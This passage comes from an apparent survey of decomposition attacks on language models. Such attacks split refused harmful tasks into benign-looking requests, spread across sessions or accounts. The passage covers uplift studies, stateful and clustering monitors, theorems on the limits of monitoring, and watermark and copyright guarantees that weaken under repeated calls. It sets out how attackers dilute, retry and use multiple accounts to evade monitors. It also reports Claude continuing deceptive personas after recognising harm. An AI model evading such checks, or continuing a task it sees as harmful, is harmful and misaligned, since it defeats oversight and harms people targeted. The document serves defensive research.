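| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

GPT-5 resisted direct questions and jailbreaks better than any other model in the study, but decomposition still reached 50.6% against it. Jailbreaks did better than decomposition against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most questions anyway. Decomposition therefore matters most for the models whose per-call safeguards work best. The study used only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points and small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 18.7% and 50.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

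GPT-5's answers raised the attacker's score by roughly 20 points. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions, answered the pieces and combined the answers itself. With them, it scored 50.6%. GPT-5's own score of 1.3% is a misleading baseline because refusals count as wrong answers, and random guessing among four options would score 25%. If the attacker guessed whenever it didn't know an answer, a score of 50.6% would mean that it knew about a third of the answers. The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them.

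The sub-questions were also less harmless than shares of a secret. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%. Per-call safeguards blocked more than half of them, so the attacker relied on the answers to the rest.

Brown and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions when GPT-4.1 was the strong model. One possible explanation is that a system with more calls and more text to reason over might do better at any question. To check this, they applied decomposition to ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model answers when asked directly, and it did worse than asking directly. Decomposition therefore helps only when the strong model would refuse the whole question, which rules out extra computation as a general explanation for the gains. The runs in which Qwen2.5-7B did everything itself are a more direct check because they used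 the refused questions. In those runs, accuracy stayed around 30% however many sub-questions the model produced.

The improved method used more pieces and a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to split questions better. All 700 training examples came from benign questions. A provider who screened that data for harmful content would have had no reason to object to it.

### Detecting the pieces, one request at a time

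To test detection, Brown and colleagues mixed pieces of the refused questions with pieces of ordinary WMDP questions and used a classifier to try to tell them apart. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Llama-Guard-3-8B, a publicly available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on decomposed requests and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the prompts that the attack produced raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. Decomposed requests were still harder to detect than jailbreaks, even though a defender would not normally have samples from the attacker's tool to train on.

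The test is harder than screening general traffic because both the harmful and the harmless requests concern sensitive biology and cybersecurity. The labels also depend on where a request came from. A piece of a refused question counts as harmful even if it reads exactly like a student's question, so a classifier that sees the piece alone could label it correctly only by luck.

### Keeping the most suspicious requests

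A stateful monitor judges each request together with earlier ones. The simplest version reads the user's last few dozen requests. It did well when at least one request in ten was harmful. But an attacker can space out the harmful requests with so many harmless ones that the monitor no longer reads the harmful ones together.

Brown and colleagues instead keep a buffer for each user. The trained classifier scores every request, and the buffer holds the 30 with the highest scores, however old they are. A second model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is an attacker, in which case the provider blocks further requests. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama-Guard-3-8B, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Much of the benefit therefore depends on a second model that can connect the stored requests. The method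 adds one model call per new request and a little storage.

Dilution also weakens the buffer, because the scores that decide which requests enter it are based on one request at a time. An AUC of 0.76 means that a harmless request outranks a harmful one 24% of the time. If a user sends 10 harmful requests among 400, about 94 harmless ones will outrank each harmful one on average, and the buffer holds only 30. Some harmful requests will still get in, since their scores vary, but the second model may see too few to recognise a pattern.

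At a threshold that caught 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of the users the monitor flagged were attackers. This share hardly changed whether one request in ten was harmful or one in 4,000, which Brown and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. At the most extreme dilutions, however, the stable share may simply reflect how many attackers were in the sample. They describe histories of at most 400 requests, and at one harmful request in 1,000, most histories of that length would contain none, so the monitor would have nothing to detect. Even at one in ten, a provider that blocked every flagged user would block about four innocent users for each attacker.

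The method also assumes that the provider can link all of an attacker's requests to one account.

### Cases from real use

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself. Brown and colleagues cite the case as an example of decomposition, because the group split its intrusions into many requests that looked plausible in isolation. The group also disguised its purpose by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic responded in part by identifying and banning the accounts, which required evidence from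 more than one request.

Anthropic's next major collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Its clearest comparison involves an Iranian actor who built malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the projects into ordinary web-development requests and spread them over smaller sessions. The size of the difference is unknown because Anthropic gives no success rate for the fragmented requests.

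A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. A buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain dual-use goods while avoiding European export controls. The requests involved price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic describes them as "individually mundane". A safeguard could hardly have caught any one of these requests, because the harm depended on who would receive the goods.

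Harmless answers can add up to a harmful result even when nobody has split up a forbidden task. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary roleplay service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. In a few conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in persona.

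Anthropic detected all these cases itself and chose them because they were notable. They show that people use decomposition against deployed models, but we can't use them to estimate how common it is or how often it goes unnoticed.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, recovered prompt logs from machines on which attackers had used AI coding tools. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, its August 2026 post, reports that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way around safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine put this method in its headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, but Cisco Talos lists it among several simple methods. Many attackers merely claimed to own the systems they were targeting, or described the work as a security competition. Cisco Talos didn't count how often each method appeared. A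 provider that fixed decomposition alone would probably have stopped only some of these attackers.

A refusal can also come too late. In one of the logs, a model helped an attacker build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test his own network. The model began to object as the real purpose became clear, but by then it had delivered the tool's basic functions.

### Whether the pieces are available elsewhere

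A sceptic may object that harmless pieces are, almost by definition, easy to find, and that refusing to provide information prevents nothing if a textbook, a search engine or an unrestricted model would supply it. This is true of many published attacks. A jailbreak that extracts what a weak open model would have written anyway gives the attacker no added capability, however high its success rate. One attacker in the Cisco Talos logs abandoned a model that refused and finished the task with an uncensored one.

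Uplift measurements can test this objection because they subtract what the attacker could do alone. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test, giving the attacker stronger open-weight models and using six pieces per question.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

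An attacker with Qwen3-235B gained nothing measurable from decomposing questions for GPT-5 (0 points, give or take six), though Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points. The large uplift for Llama-3.1-405B is misleading. The model scored 34% alone partly because it refused questions, and attackers can remove refusals from open-weight models with modest extra training. The test somewhat favors Qwen3, since a Qwen3 model helped to set the answer key. Even so, the objection gets stronger as open models improve. Uplift figures go out of date as their baseline models do, and all the models in this study are now more than a year old.

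The baseline also covers less than the objection does, because it is only the score of a weak model answering from memory, without a search engine. A patient person with internet access might do better, so uplift over the weak model may overstate uplift over everything the attacker has. Carrying out a harmful project also takes much more than choosing the right answer from four options.

The pieces can still matter when each is public, because finding, adapting and joining them takes work, and a model can do much of it. Brown and colleagues note that an attacker who has the same model as a provider can still gain from the provider's service if the provider runs the model a hundred times faster. Anthropic accordingly judges uplift in cyber operations by speed, scale and depth, which multiple-choice tests don't measure well.

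It is less clear how much skill the attacker must supply. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the work rather than in technical skill. Cisco Talos found that skill still largely determined what attackers achieved, and that novices ended up with tools they could barely maintain. The two findings may be compatible, since it takes skill to know which pieces to ask for and to notice when they don't fit together.

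The observed cases suggest that uplift varies widely. Anthropic judged that one researcher working on dangerous influenza strains had received mostly clerical help, in part because its safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Neither case was compared with similar work done without the model, so investigators could only estimate the uplift rather than measure it.

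## Judging many requests together

A stateful monitor can detect a divided task only if it groups the requests that make up the task. The per-user buffer groups requests from one account. Other designs differ in what they store, how they group requests and when they judge them.

### What a monitor stores and when it decides

The fullest record a monitor can keep is the text of every earlier request and answer, but this soon becomes too long to reread at each call. The monitor can instead keep a short cumulative summary and update it after each request. It can also store each request as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar requests by comparing numbers. A capability ledger lists only what the service has already released. Suppose a harmful program needs components X, Y and Z. If the ledger contains X and Z, the monitor blocks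 a request for Y. To do this, the monitor needs a catalogue of harmful tasks and their components. *Paranoid Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes a ledger because ordinary monitors gave harmless agent records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once the records exceeded 30,000 tokens.

Which requests the monitor groups together matters as much as what it records about them. If it keeps a separate record for each account, someone can get components X, Y and Z by requesting each from a different account. A single record for the whole service prevents this, but if three strangers each request one component for a harmless purpose, the monitor refuses the last request.

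A monitor that decides before the model answers adds little delay, but it must predict what the answer will contain. Checking the finished answer instead makes the user wait longer for the first word, because the service must hold the text back until the check is done. *THRD* (2026) avoids this wait by judging each answer after delivery and using the verdict at the next turn, on the grounds that a single partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful task. If an answer does complete one, the verdict comes too late to block it.

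### Monitors that follow one conversation

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes an early design in which a separate model, trained on human-labelled conversations, checks the whole dialogue for hidden malicious intent and alerts the main model. This reduced attack success by 51.2%.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, describe TurnGate, a monitor with a more precise target. It tries to block the first answer that would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harm. Blocking earlier may interrupt someone harmless, and blocking later doesn't help because the person already has the information. They generated 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, half of them harmful, labelled the answer to block in each harmful one, and trained a four-billion-parameter model to find it.

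On new conversations, TurnGate blocked 41.4% of the harmful ones at exactly the decisive turn, blocked 40.9% earlier, and missed 17.7%. It also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless conversations, which Shen and colleagues had designed to resemble the harmful ones. The classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B, given the same text, missed 99.8% of the attacks. TurnGate did worse outside its training material; a version trained only on chemistry missed half of the cybersecurity attacks. An automated attacker that could react to each block succeeded 26% of the time when allowed a small number of attempts and just under 68% when allowed five times as many.

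Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the model's answers, because the same questions become harmful only when the model answers them in detail. This is right in principle, but their results don't show that reading the answers explains TurnGate's success. They also tested GPT-5.2 as a monitor without special training. It missed 41% of attacks when it read only the user's requests and 79% when it also read the answers, though reading the answers halved the number of harmless conversations it interrupted. TurnGate's advantage may come more from its training on labelled turns.

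### Grouping requests by their content

A monitor that follows one conversation or account misses a task that someone spreads over several. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups requests from all accounts by similarity. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then computes an embedding of the request and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.

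The system keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. A second model reads them if the new request is fairly suspicious, or if the highest suspicion scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold. Several mildly suspicious requests from different accounts can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. About 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay, because the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres and seldom calls the second model.

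To test this, Brown and colleagues hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises in a stream of ordinary coding and web conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor denied at least one of its requests. With ten benign conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor alone caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both with false alarms in about 1.5% of benign conversations. For 272 harmful conversations, that means about 400 benign ones with a refusal. Misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred on a real service, so an even larger share of the users refused would be innocent.

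Clustering also detected ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. But it works only if the parts of an attack are similar enough to be grouped together, and Brown and colleagues concede that a determined attacker can still hide the connection between them.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no account information. It uses two encoders, models that turn text into embeddings. The first represents the literal meaning of a request. Sun and colleagues trained the second to give similar embeddings to the parts of one harmful task, even when those parts seem to have little in common. If a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if the request's embedding from the second encoder is close to that of any earlier request.

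The first part of a new kind of attack usually gets through. In one test, TwinGate first blocked an attack at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks. It also blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests, compared with more than 10% for a monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests.

TwinGate has to store everyone's requests, and one 40-gigabyte graphics processor holds about six million. That is 100 minutes of traffic at a thousand requests a second, the rate in the storage test. The system worked almost as well when it merged similar entries and kept a quarter as many, which would extend the record to just under seven hours. More hardware would extend it further, but Sun and colleagues note that keeping user data indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

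### Recognising harm once the parts are together

A monitor that sees every relevant request must still work out what they mean together. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested a related ability in 15 models. They split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of text from unrelated books, and asked the model to describe the complete procedure. For comparison, they inserted the original request in one piece.

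When the request was in one piece, 95% to 100% of responses were safe on average, depending on the length of the text. When it was split into fragments, the average was 55% without any surrounding text and 42% at 64,000 tokens. At the longest length, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses about 78% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 6%. A response counted as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the harmful request, which is a lenient standard.

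When Fu and colleagues split harmless tasks in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of them, so an inability to connect the fragments doesn't fully explain the models' unsafe responses. On the type of puzzle that required the most inference, it solved every harmless case at 64,000 tokens but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones.

At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses rose from 12% at the lowest reasoning setting to 63% at the highest. Safety training also helped. Two safety-trained versions of a smaller model responded safely to 82% and 55% of fragmented requests, up from 34% for the original, but they also refused 41% and 36% of harmless test prompts, up from 1.6%.

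Fu and colleagues tested models that were trying to be helpful. A monitor has an easier job because it is explicitly told to judge whether the material is harmful, but that judgment is still hard. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a later paper with the same lead author as *TwinGate*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a 35-billion-parameter model whether small sets of requests completed a harmful task. Its AUC was 0.76, and a threshold low enough to catch every harmful set also flagged 48% of the others.

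### Who receives the answers

Better models may solve the recognition problem, but Sun and colleagues' main result is about a difficulty that would remain even if a monitor knew exactly which components each request provides.

They distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from the same account. An access coalition is a party that can combine all the answers it receives, such as one person with ten accounts or ten people who share a folder. A coalition can span many linkable groups, and a linkable group, such as a shared office account, can contain several coalitions. The monitor has information about the linkable groups, but the harm depends on the coalitions.

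Suppose three seemingly unconnected accounts request X, Y and Z. In one case, a single attacker controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In another, the accounts belong to three unrelated programmers who each need one component. The service's records can be identical in both cases, down to the wording and timing of each request. When they are, a monitor makes the same decisions in both cases, or makes them with the same probabilities if it uses random choices. It must either allow all three requests, which lets the attacker succeed in the first case, or block at least one, which turns away an innocent programmer in the second.

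A more capable monitor has the same limitation. Any summary, embedding or suspicion score it computes from the records will also be the same in both worlds, and so will the model's proposed answers, because the model receives the same requests.

### The trade-off when attackers get one attempt

The two worlds show that a monitor can't always be right. To calculate how many innocent people it must turn away, Sun and colleagues assume that attack and benign requests for the same component are exchangeable, meaning that nothing in the records makes any one request more likely than another to be the attacker's.

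Suppose one attacker and ten innocent users each request Y. If the monitor blocks the attacker's request with probability r, it must also block each innocent request with probability r. On average, it therefore blocks 10r innocent requests, or five if it stops the attacker half the time.

An attack fails if even one component is missing, so the defender should withhold the component that the fewest innocent users want. Let D be the number of innocent requests for that component, added up over all the harmful tasks that the defender wants to prevent. If there are two tasks and the smallest numbers are 10 and 30, D is 40. Let B be the number of innocent requests that the defender is willing to deny on average. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is then

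1 − B/D

or zero if B is larger than D. With D = 40 and B = 10, three-quarters of attacks succeed. A very crude policy achieves this optimum. With probability B/D, it blocks the least-wanted component of every task for everyone, and otherwise it blocks nothing. Under the assumptions, a monitor with unlimited computing power and a perfect memory of all requests could do no better.

The formula also assumes that attackers need the service for every component, that they try once for each, and that no two tasks share a component. The last assumption somewhat overstates the burden of defence, because blocking a shared component disrupts several tasks at once. In Sun and colleagues' data, extensive sharing reduced the burden of full protection by about a quarter.

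Exchangeability matters much more. Many customers keep the same account for years. If most of the innocent requests for a component come from a few familiar accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can block that component for new accounts only. In Sun and colleagues' data, this could stop every one-attempt attack while denying about 0.8% of the innocent requests. If every innocent user also had a new account, stopping every such attack would mean denying 17.5%. Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random groupings with a policy of blocking new accounts and a limit of 1% on denials. The median attack success rate was 80%, and most results lay between 36% and 91%. Public data don't show which grouping is closest to the traffic of a real service, so a provider can't determine from the theorem alone how well its monitor could work.

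### The trade-off when attackers can retry

Attackers and innocent users can both try again after being blocked, so a defender who wants to withhold a component must block every attempt by everyone who asks for it.

Let R be the number of attempts that each person makes before giving up, and β the share of innocent requests that the monitor denies, counting retries. Let d be the share of innocent users who want one of the components that the defender would withhold. If there is one harmful task with four equally popular components, d is 0.25. Sun and colleagues prove that, if attack and innocent requests remain exchangeable after each block, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

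1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))

or zero if this is negative. Take d = 0.25 and β = 1%. With one attempt, the fraction is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so 96.0% of attacks succeed. With five attempts, the denominator is 0.25 × (5 − 4 × 0.01) = 1.24. The fraction falls to about 0.008, and 99.2% of attacks succeed. Out of a thousand attacks, the best possible monitor stops 40 in the first case and 8 in the second. As R grows, the attack success rate approaches 100%.

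This decline depends on how we count denials. An innocent user who is denied on all five attempts adds five denials to β. If f is instead the share of innocent users who never get an answer, the lowest achievable rate is 1 − f/d for any number of attempts, or 96.0% when f = 1%. An ideal monitor therefore needn't turn away more people when attackers can retry, although it has to turn the same people away more often.

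Real monitors also often block one version of a request and allow another. In one variant of Sun and colleagues' experiment, the attack success rates against two monitors were zero and 9% with a single attempt, but about 99% for both after one retry. An attacker can also learn from each decision which requests get through, but the defender never finds out whether a blocked request came from an attacker.

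### Ten policies and 91 tasks

For the experiment, Sun and colleagues used synthetic programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it outright and a smaller model failed to complete it alone but succeeded with a commercial service's answers to separate requests. The main dataset has 91 tasks that need 365 components in total, plus 11,393 benign requests for the same components. Sun and colleagues ran the code from each answer to check that it provided the component.

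The comparison covered ten policies, including one without any defence. To count as usable, a policy could deny at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives results for 21 test tasks, with one attempt per component. All ten policies met the limit for unrelated requests.

| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matched benign requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
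| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Harm classifier for the current request | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Model with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Ledger written by a model | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger based on similarity to known components | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Ledger with perfect recognition | 0% | 22.3% |

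Only the cumulative summary stopped any attacks within both limits, and it stopped about one in forty. On 11 further families of tasks that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded against every policy within the limits, and all succeeded after one retry. Defence was easier when fewer innocent people wanted the same components. With one benign request for each attack request, the cumulative summary held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% with five attempts.

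The zeros in the table are weak evidence against the original systems. Sun and colleagues adapted each design to read only requests, and they used a small judge with two billion parameters for every policy that needed one. Their version of TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens of each request. Fixing this improved its recognition of components, but it still blocked no attacks within the limits. TwinGate probably did better in its original test because the benign requests there did not have to provide the same capabilities as the attacks.

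The last row is more informative because it doesn't depend on the quality of a model. Its ledger had exact information about which component each request provided. A single ledger for the whole service stopped every attack but denied more than a fifth of the matched benign requests. When Sun and colleagues kept a separate ledger for each linkable group and the attacker used a new account each time, the ledgers denied no requests and stopped no attacks. A monitor that also had information about who pooled the answers would stop every attack without denying any benign requests.

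Whether a fifth is too many depends on which users the provider counts. In one of the replays, only 0.061% of benign requests asked for a component of a harmful task, so the perfect ledger would deny about 0.016% of all benign requests. Sun and colleagues object that this figure understates the defence's harm to legitimate users, because people who legitimately need those components would still lose about a quarter of their requests. A provider might accept that for components of a biological weapon, but hardly for routine security software. Such a ledger would also need a complete catalogue of harmful tasks, which no provider has.

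### Identity, fees and authorization

The theorems apply to monitors that rely only on request records. A service can do better if it has independent evidence of who combines the answers, or if it makes extra accounts and attempts costly. Sun and colleagues mention several such measures, all of which take away some of users' access or privacy, but don't test them.

Reliable identity checks would make it harder for one person to pose as several. But they would exclude people who lack the required documents, and could deter people from asking about an illness or a legal problem under their own name. A thief or a government might also obtain the service's records, which would link sensitive questions to real people. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this risk by letting users prove that they have only one account without revealing who they are. But the monitor would still need a long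 history for each pseudonym, and the questions themselves can identify someone. Neither identity checks nor these credentials would detect several verified people sharing their answers.

A fee or waiting period for new accounts doesn't require users to give their names, but its weakness is that attackers may need very few accounts. In the tests on unfamiliar tasks, an attacker who used a new account for every request needed between three and six accounts per task on average, even with up to five attempts per component. A fee of $10 per account would have added at most about $55 to the cost of an attack. A criminal group could easily afford this, but the fee could keep out a student in a poor country. Limits on the number of requests per account have little effect on someone who sends only one request from each account.

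Authorization would confine the burden to sensitive uses. A service could answer most questions anonymously but require proof of a legitimate purpose, such as employment at a security firm, before it provides certain components. The service would have to recognize requests for those components, which monitors already do fairly well. Five of the eight scoring methods that Sun and colleagues examined could distinguish requests for listed components from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. Independent researchers and hobbyists would find it hardest to qualify, and someone would have to judge their applications. The provider would also have to decide which components to restrict, though many are ordinary software. Where users need only a program's result, the service could instead run the program in a restricted environment and keep the code, leaving less for anyone to combine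 elsewhere.

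## Output guarantees that fail under repetition, and ones that hold

A provider that can't tell who is combining its answers can try to limit what those answers reveal to anyone. It then doesn't need a monitor to recognise dangerous combinations, because a proof covers every combination in advance. Some of these guarantees hold exactly for one call but give no protection after a few hundred. Others weaken at a known rate, so the provider can calculate how many calls it can allow.

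### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Generative models sometimes reproduce their training material. To rule this out, Vyas, Kakade and Barak, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), proposed a definition called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work c, it needs a "safe" model whose training data did not include c. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

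p(y given x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y given x)

The inequality also holds for any set of outputs, such as everything substantially similar to c. A model without access to c is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage of it. If its probability of doing so is 10⁻³⁰ and k is 10, the protected model's probability is at most about 10⁻²⁷.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, train a model on each half, and give each output the smaller of its two probabilities. A work that appears in only one half gets a tiny probability from the other half's model. The smaller values no longer sum to 1, so software divides them by their sum, and that sum determines k. If the sum is 1/2, every probability doubles and k is 1. The more the two models disagree about a prompt, the larger k is.

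Now suppose a user makes n calls. The probability of a whole series of answers is a product with one factor per call, and each factor can exceed the safe model's by 2^k. Hence

probability of the n answers ≤ 2^(nk) × their probability under the safe model

even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers. With k = 1, the allowed factor is 2 for one call and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, which is enough to cancel the coincidence in the example.

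The chance that at least one of the n answers contains the whole passage remains tiny. By the union bound, it is at most n × 2^k times the safe probability. The factor 2^(nk) applies to what a user can work out from all the answers together.

### Rebuilding a training set from small biases

This weakening is a real danger, not just the result of a loose calculation. Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that for any k above zero, some model satisfies the definition and still lets a user reconstruct its entire training set.

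Suppose k = 1 and the training set is a string of bits. The safe model ignores its prompt and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other model, given the number j as a prompt, returns the jth bit of the training set. That answer has probability 1 under this model and 1/2 under the safe one, so the ratio is 2, the most the definition allows. A user who sends the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on recovers the whole training set.

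For smaller k, the model returns the correct bit with probability 2^k/2. At k = 0.1 this is 53.6%, so one answer is only slightly better than a guess. But the user can ask for the same bit repeatedly and take the majority answer. About 1,050 answers give the right bit 99% of the time, and about 6,000 per bit are enough to get all of a million bits right with the same confidence. A small k still makes this attack expensive, since extracting those 125 kilobytes takes about six billion calls.

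Nobody would build such a model for practical use, but the definition doesn't distinguish it from a harmless one. Cohen notes that the trick also works with a more realistic safe model if the biases are in a hash of each output (a short number computed from it). The user needs no prior knowledge of the works, so the copying is hardly their fault. Cohen calls a training method that permits this "tainted".

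A second construction copies a work in one call, which is possible because the two-halves method does not fix k in advance. Suppose the training algorithm stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the model returns the work when a prompt matches the description. The model trained on the half containing the work then gives it a probability of 1 and every other output a probability of zero. The other model gives the work a tiny positive probability. The method takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, so only the work stays above zero, and dividing by the sum raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds, because k is enormous for this prompt. But a provider that quotes a typical k guarantees nothing about prompts like this one, which matter most.

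An experiment had already cast doubt on the method. In *VA3*, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) fine-tuned an image model on small collections, each split into halves, with one copyrighted image making up 1% of one half. They protected the model with a filter that rejects an image if the main model is much more likely than a safe model to produce it. An attacker requested 100 images and kept the one most similar to the copyrighted image. When the filter accepted 5% of images, attacks using the image's original caption as the prompt succeeded 0.40% of the time with one request and 13.64% with 100. With prompts they optimised using the models' internals, the success rate rose from 8.52% to 77.36%.

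If every try had the same chance of success, the two rates after 100 tries would have been 33% and nearly 100%, so the five target images probably differed in difficulty. Cohen also points out that the original theorem doesn't directly apply to the experiment, because Li and colleagues fixed the share of images the filter accepts instead of fixing k. Cohen considers the one-try rates more significant, since a short prompt with no copyrightable content sometimes got past the filter on the first try.

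### How large a copyright budget can be

A factor of 2^(nk) is harmless if the protected text is improbable enough. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares the budget with the text's improbability for language models. If a safe model would produce a passage with probability 2^(−S), a budget of S bits or more allows the protected model to produce it every time. For a typical stretch of 50 protected tokens, S was about 230.

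*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that mixes a strong model with a safe "anchor" and counts each token against a budget for the whole text. Vijayavallabh calculates that a 200-token answer has a budget of about 866 bits at the developers' setting, so the certificate excludes nothing. Even with a budget of 144 bits, which is below 230 bits, the certificate allows the typical stretch with a probability of up to 63%, because it limits the average log ratio between the two models, not the largest. The method may well prevent copying in cases that its certificate doesn't cover.

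In Vijayavallabh's alternative, the anchor writes several complete drafts and the system returns one of them, chosen by any rule. With 64 drafts, an answer of any length can be at most 64 times as likely as it would be from the anchor alone. Since 64 is 2⁶, this is a limit of 6 bits per call, and the limits add up over repeated calls. The total is 228 bits after 38 calls and passes 230 on the 39th.

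That limit would apply to all users who might pool their answers, and few public services could accept it. But to exploit a larger total, an attacker would need a selection rule rigged to encode the protected text in its choices. If the rule is trustworthy, the limit hardly matters in practice, though the certificate can't be used to check this. A more practical problem is that the anchor generates every word, and the largest anchor that passed Vijayavallabh's screening had seven billion parameters, far short of the best current models.

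### A watermark that is perfect once

Watermarks are a clearer example of a guarantee that covers only one output. A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that a detector with a secret key can find. Providers don't want the watermark to make the text worse, and many schemes come with a proof that a single output has exactly the same distribution as the unmarked model's output.

Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, use an example to show how weak this guarantee is. In its smallest version, the model's whole output is a fair coin toss. The provider tosses a coin once, keeps the result as its secret key, and returns that result on every call. A single output is heads with probability 1/2, just like a fair toss. But any two outputs always match, whereas two fair tosses match only half the time. Ten fair tosses all match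 only 0.2% of the time, so a user who makes ten calls can be almost certain that something is wrong.

The proof for one output averages over all the keys the provider might have chosen. A deployed system uses one key for many calls, and for any particular key this coin always lands on the same side.

Practical schemes spread the randomness more widely. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses a long series of random numbers as the key and starts each answer at a random position in it. For a given prompt, the starting position determines the text. A key with 10,000 positions therefore allows at most 10,000 different answers to a prompt, and by the same calculation as for shared birthdays, a user has an even chance of seeing an exact repeat after about 118 calls. As long as no two calls use the same part of the key, nobody without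 the key can distinguish the answers from unwatermarked ones. A longer key postpones the problem but makes detection slower and less sensitive, because the detector has to search the whole key.

No design can avoid this trade-off completely. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detectable watermark with a fixed key can't preserve the model's distribution when users repeat a prompt. A detector can find the watermark only if the output distribution differs from the original for some keys. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two distributions overlap, and equals 1 only if they are identical. The coefficients multiply over independent calls, so an overlap of 0.99 for one answer falls to 0.37 for 100 answers and 0.007 for 500. At 500 answers, a suitable test would almost never confuse the two models.

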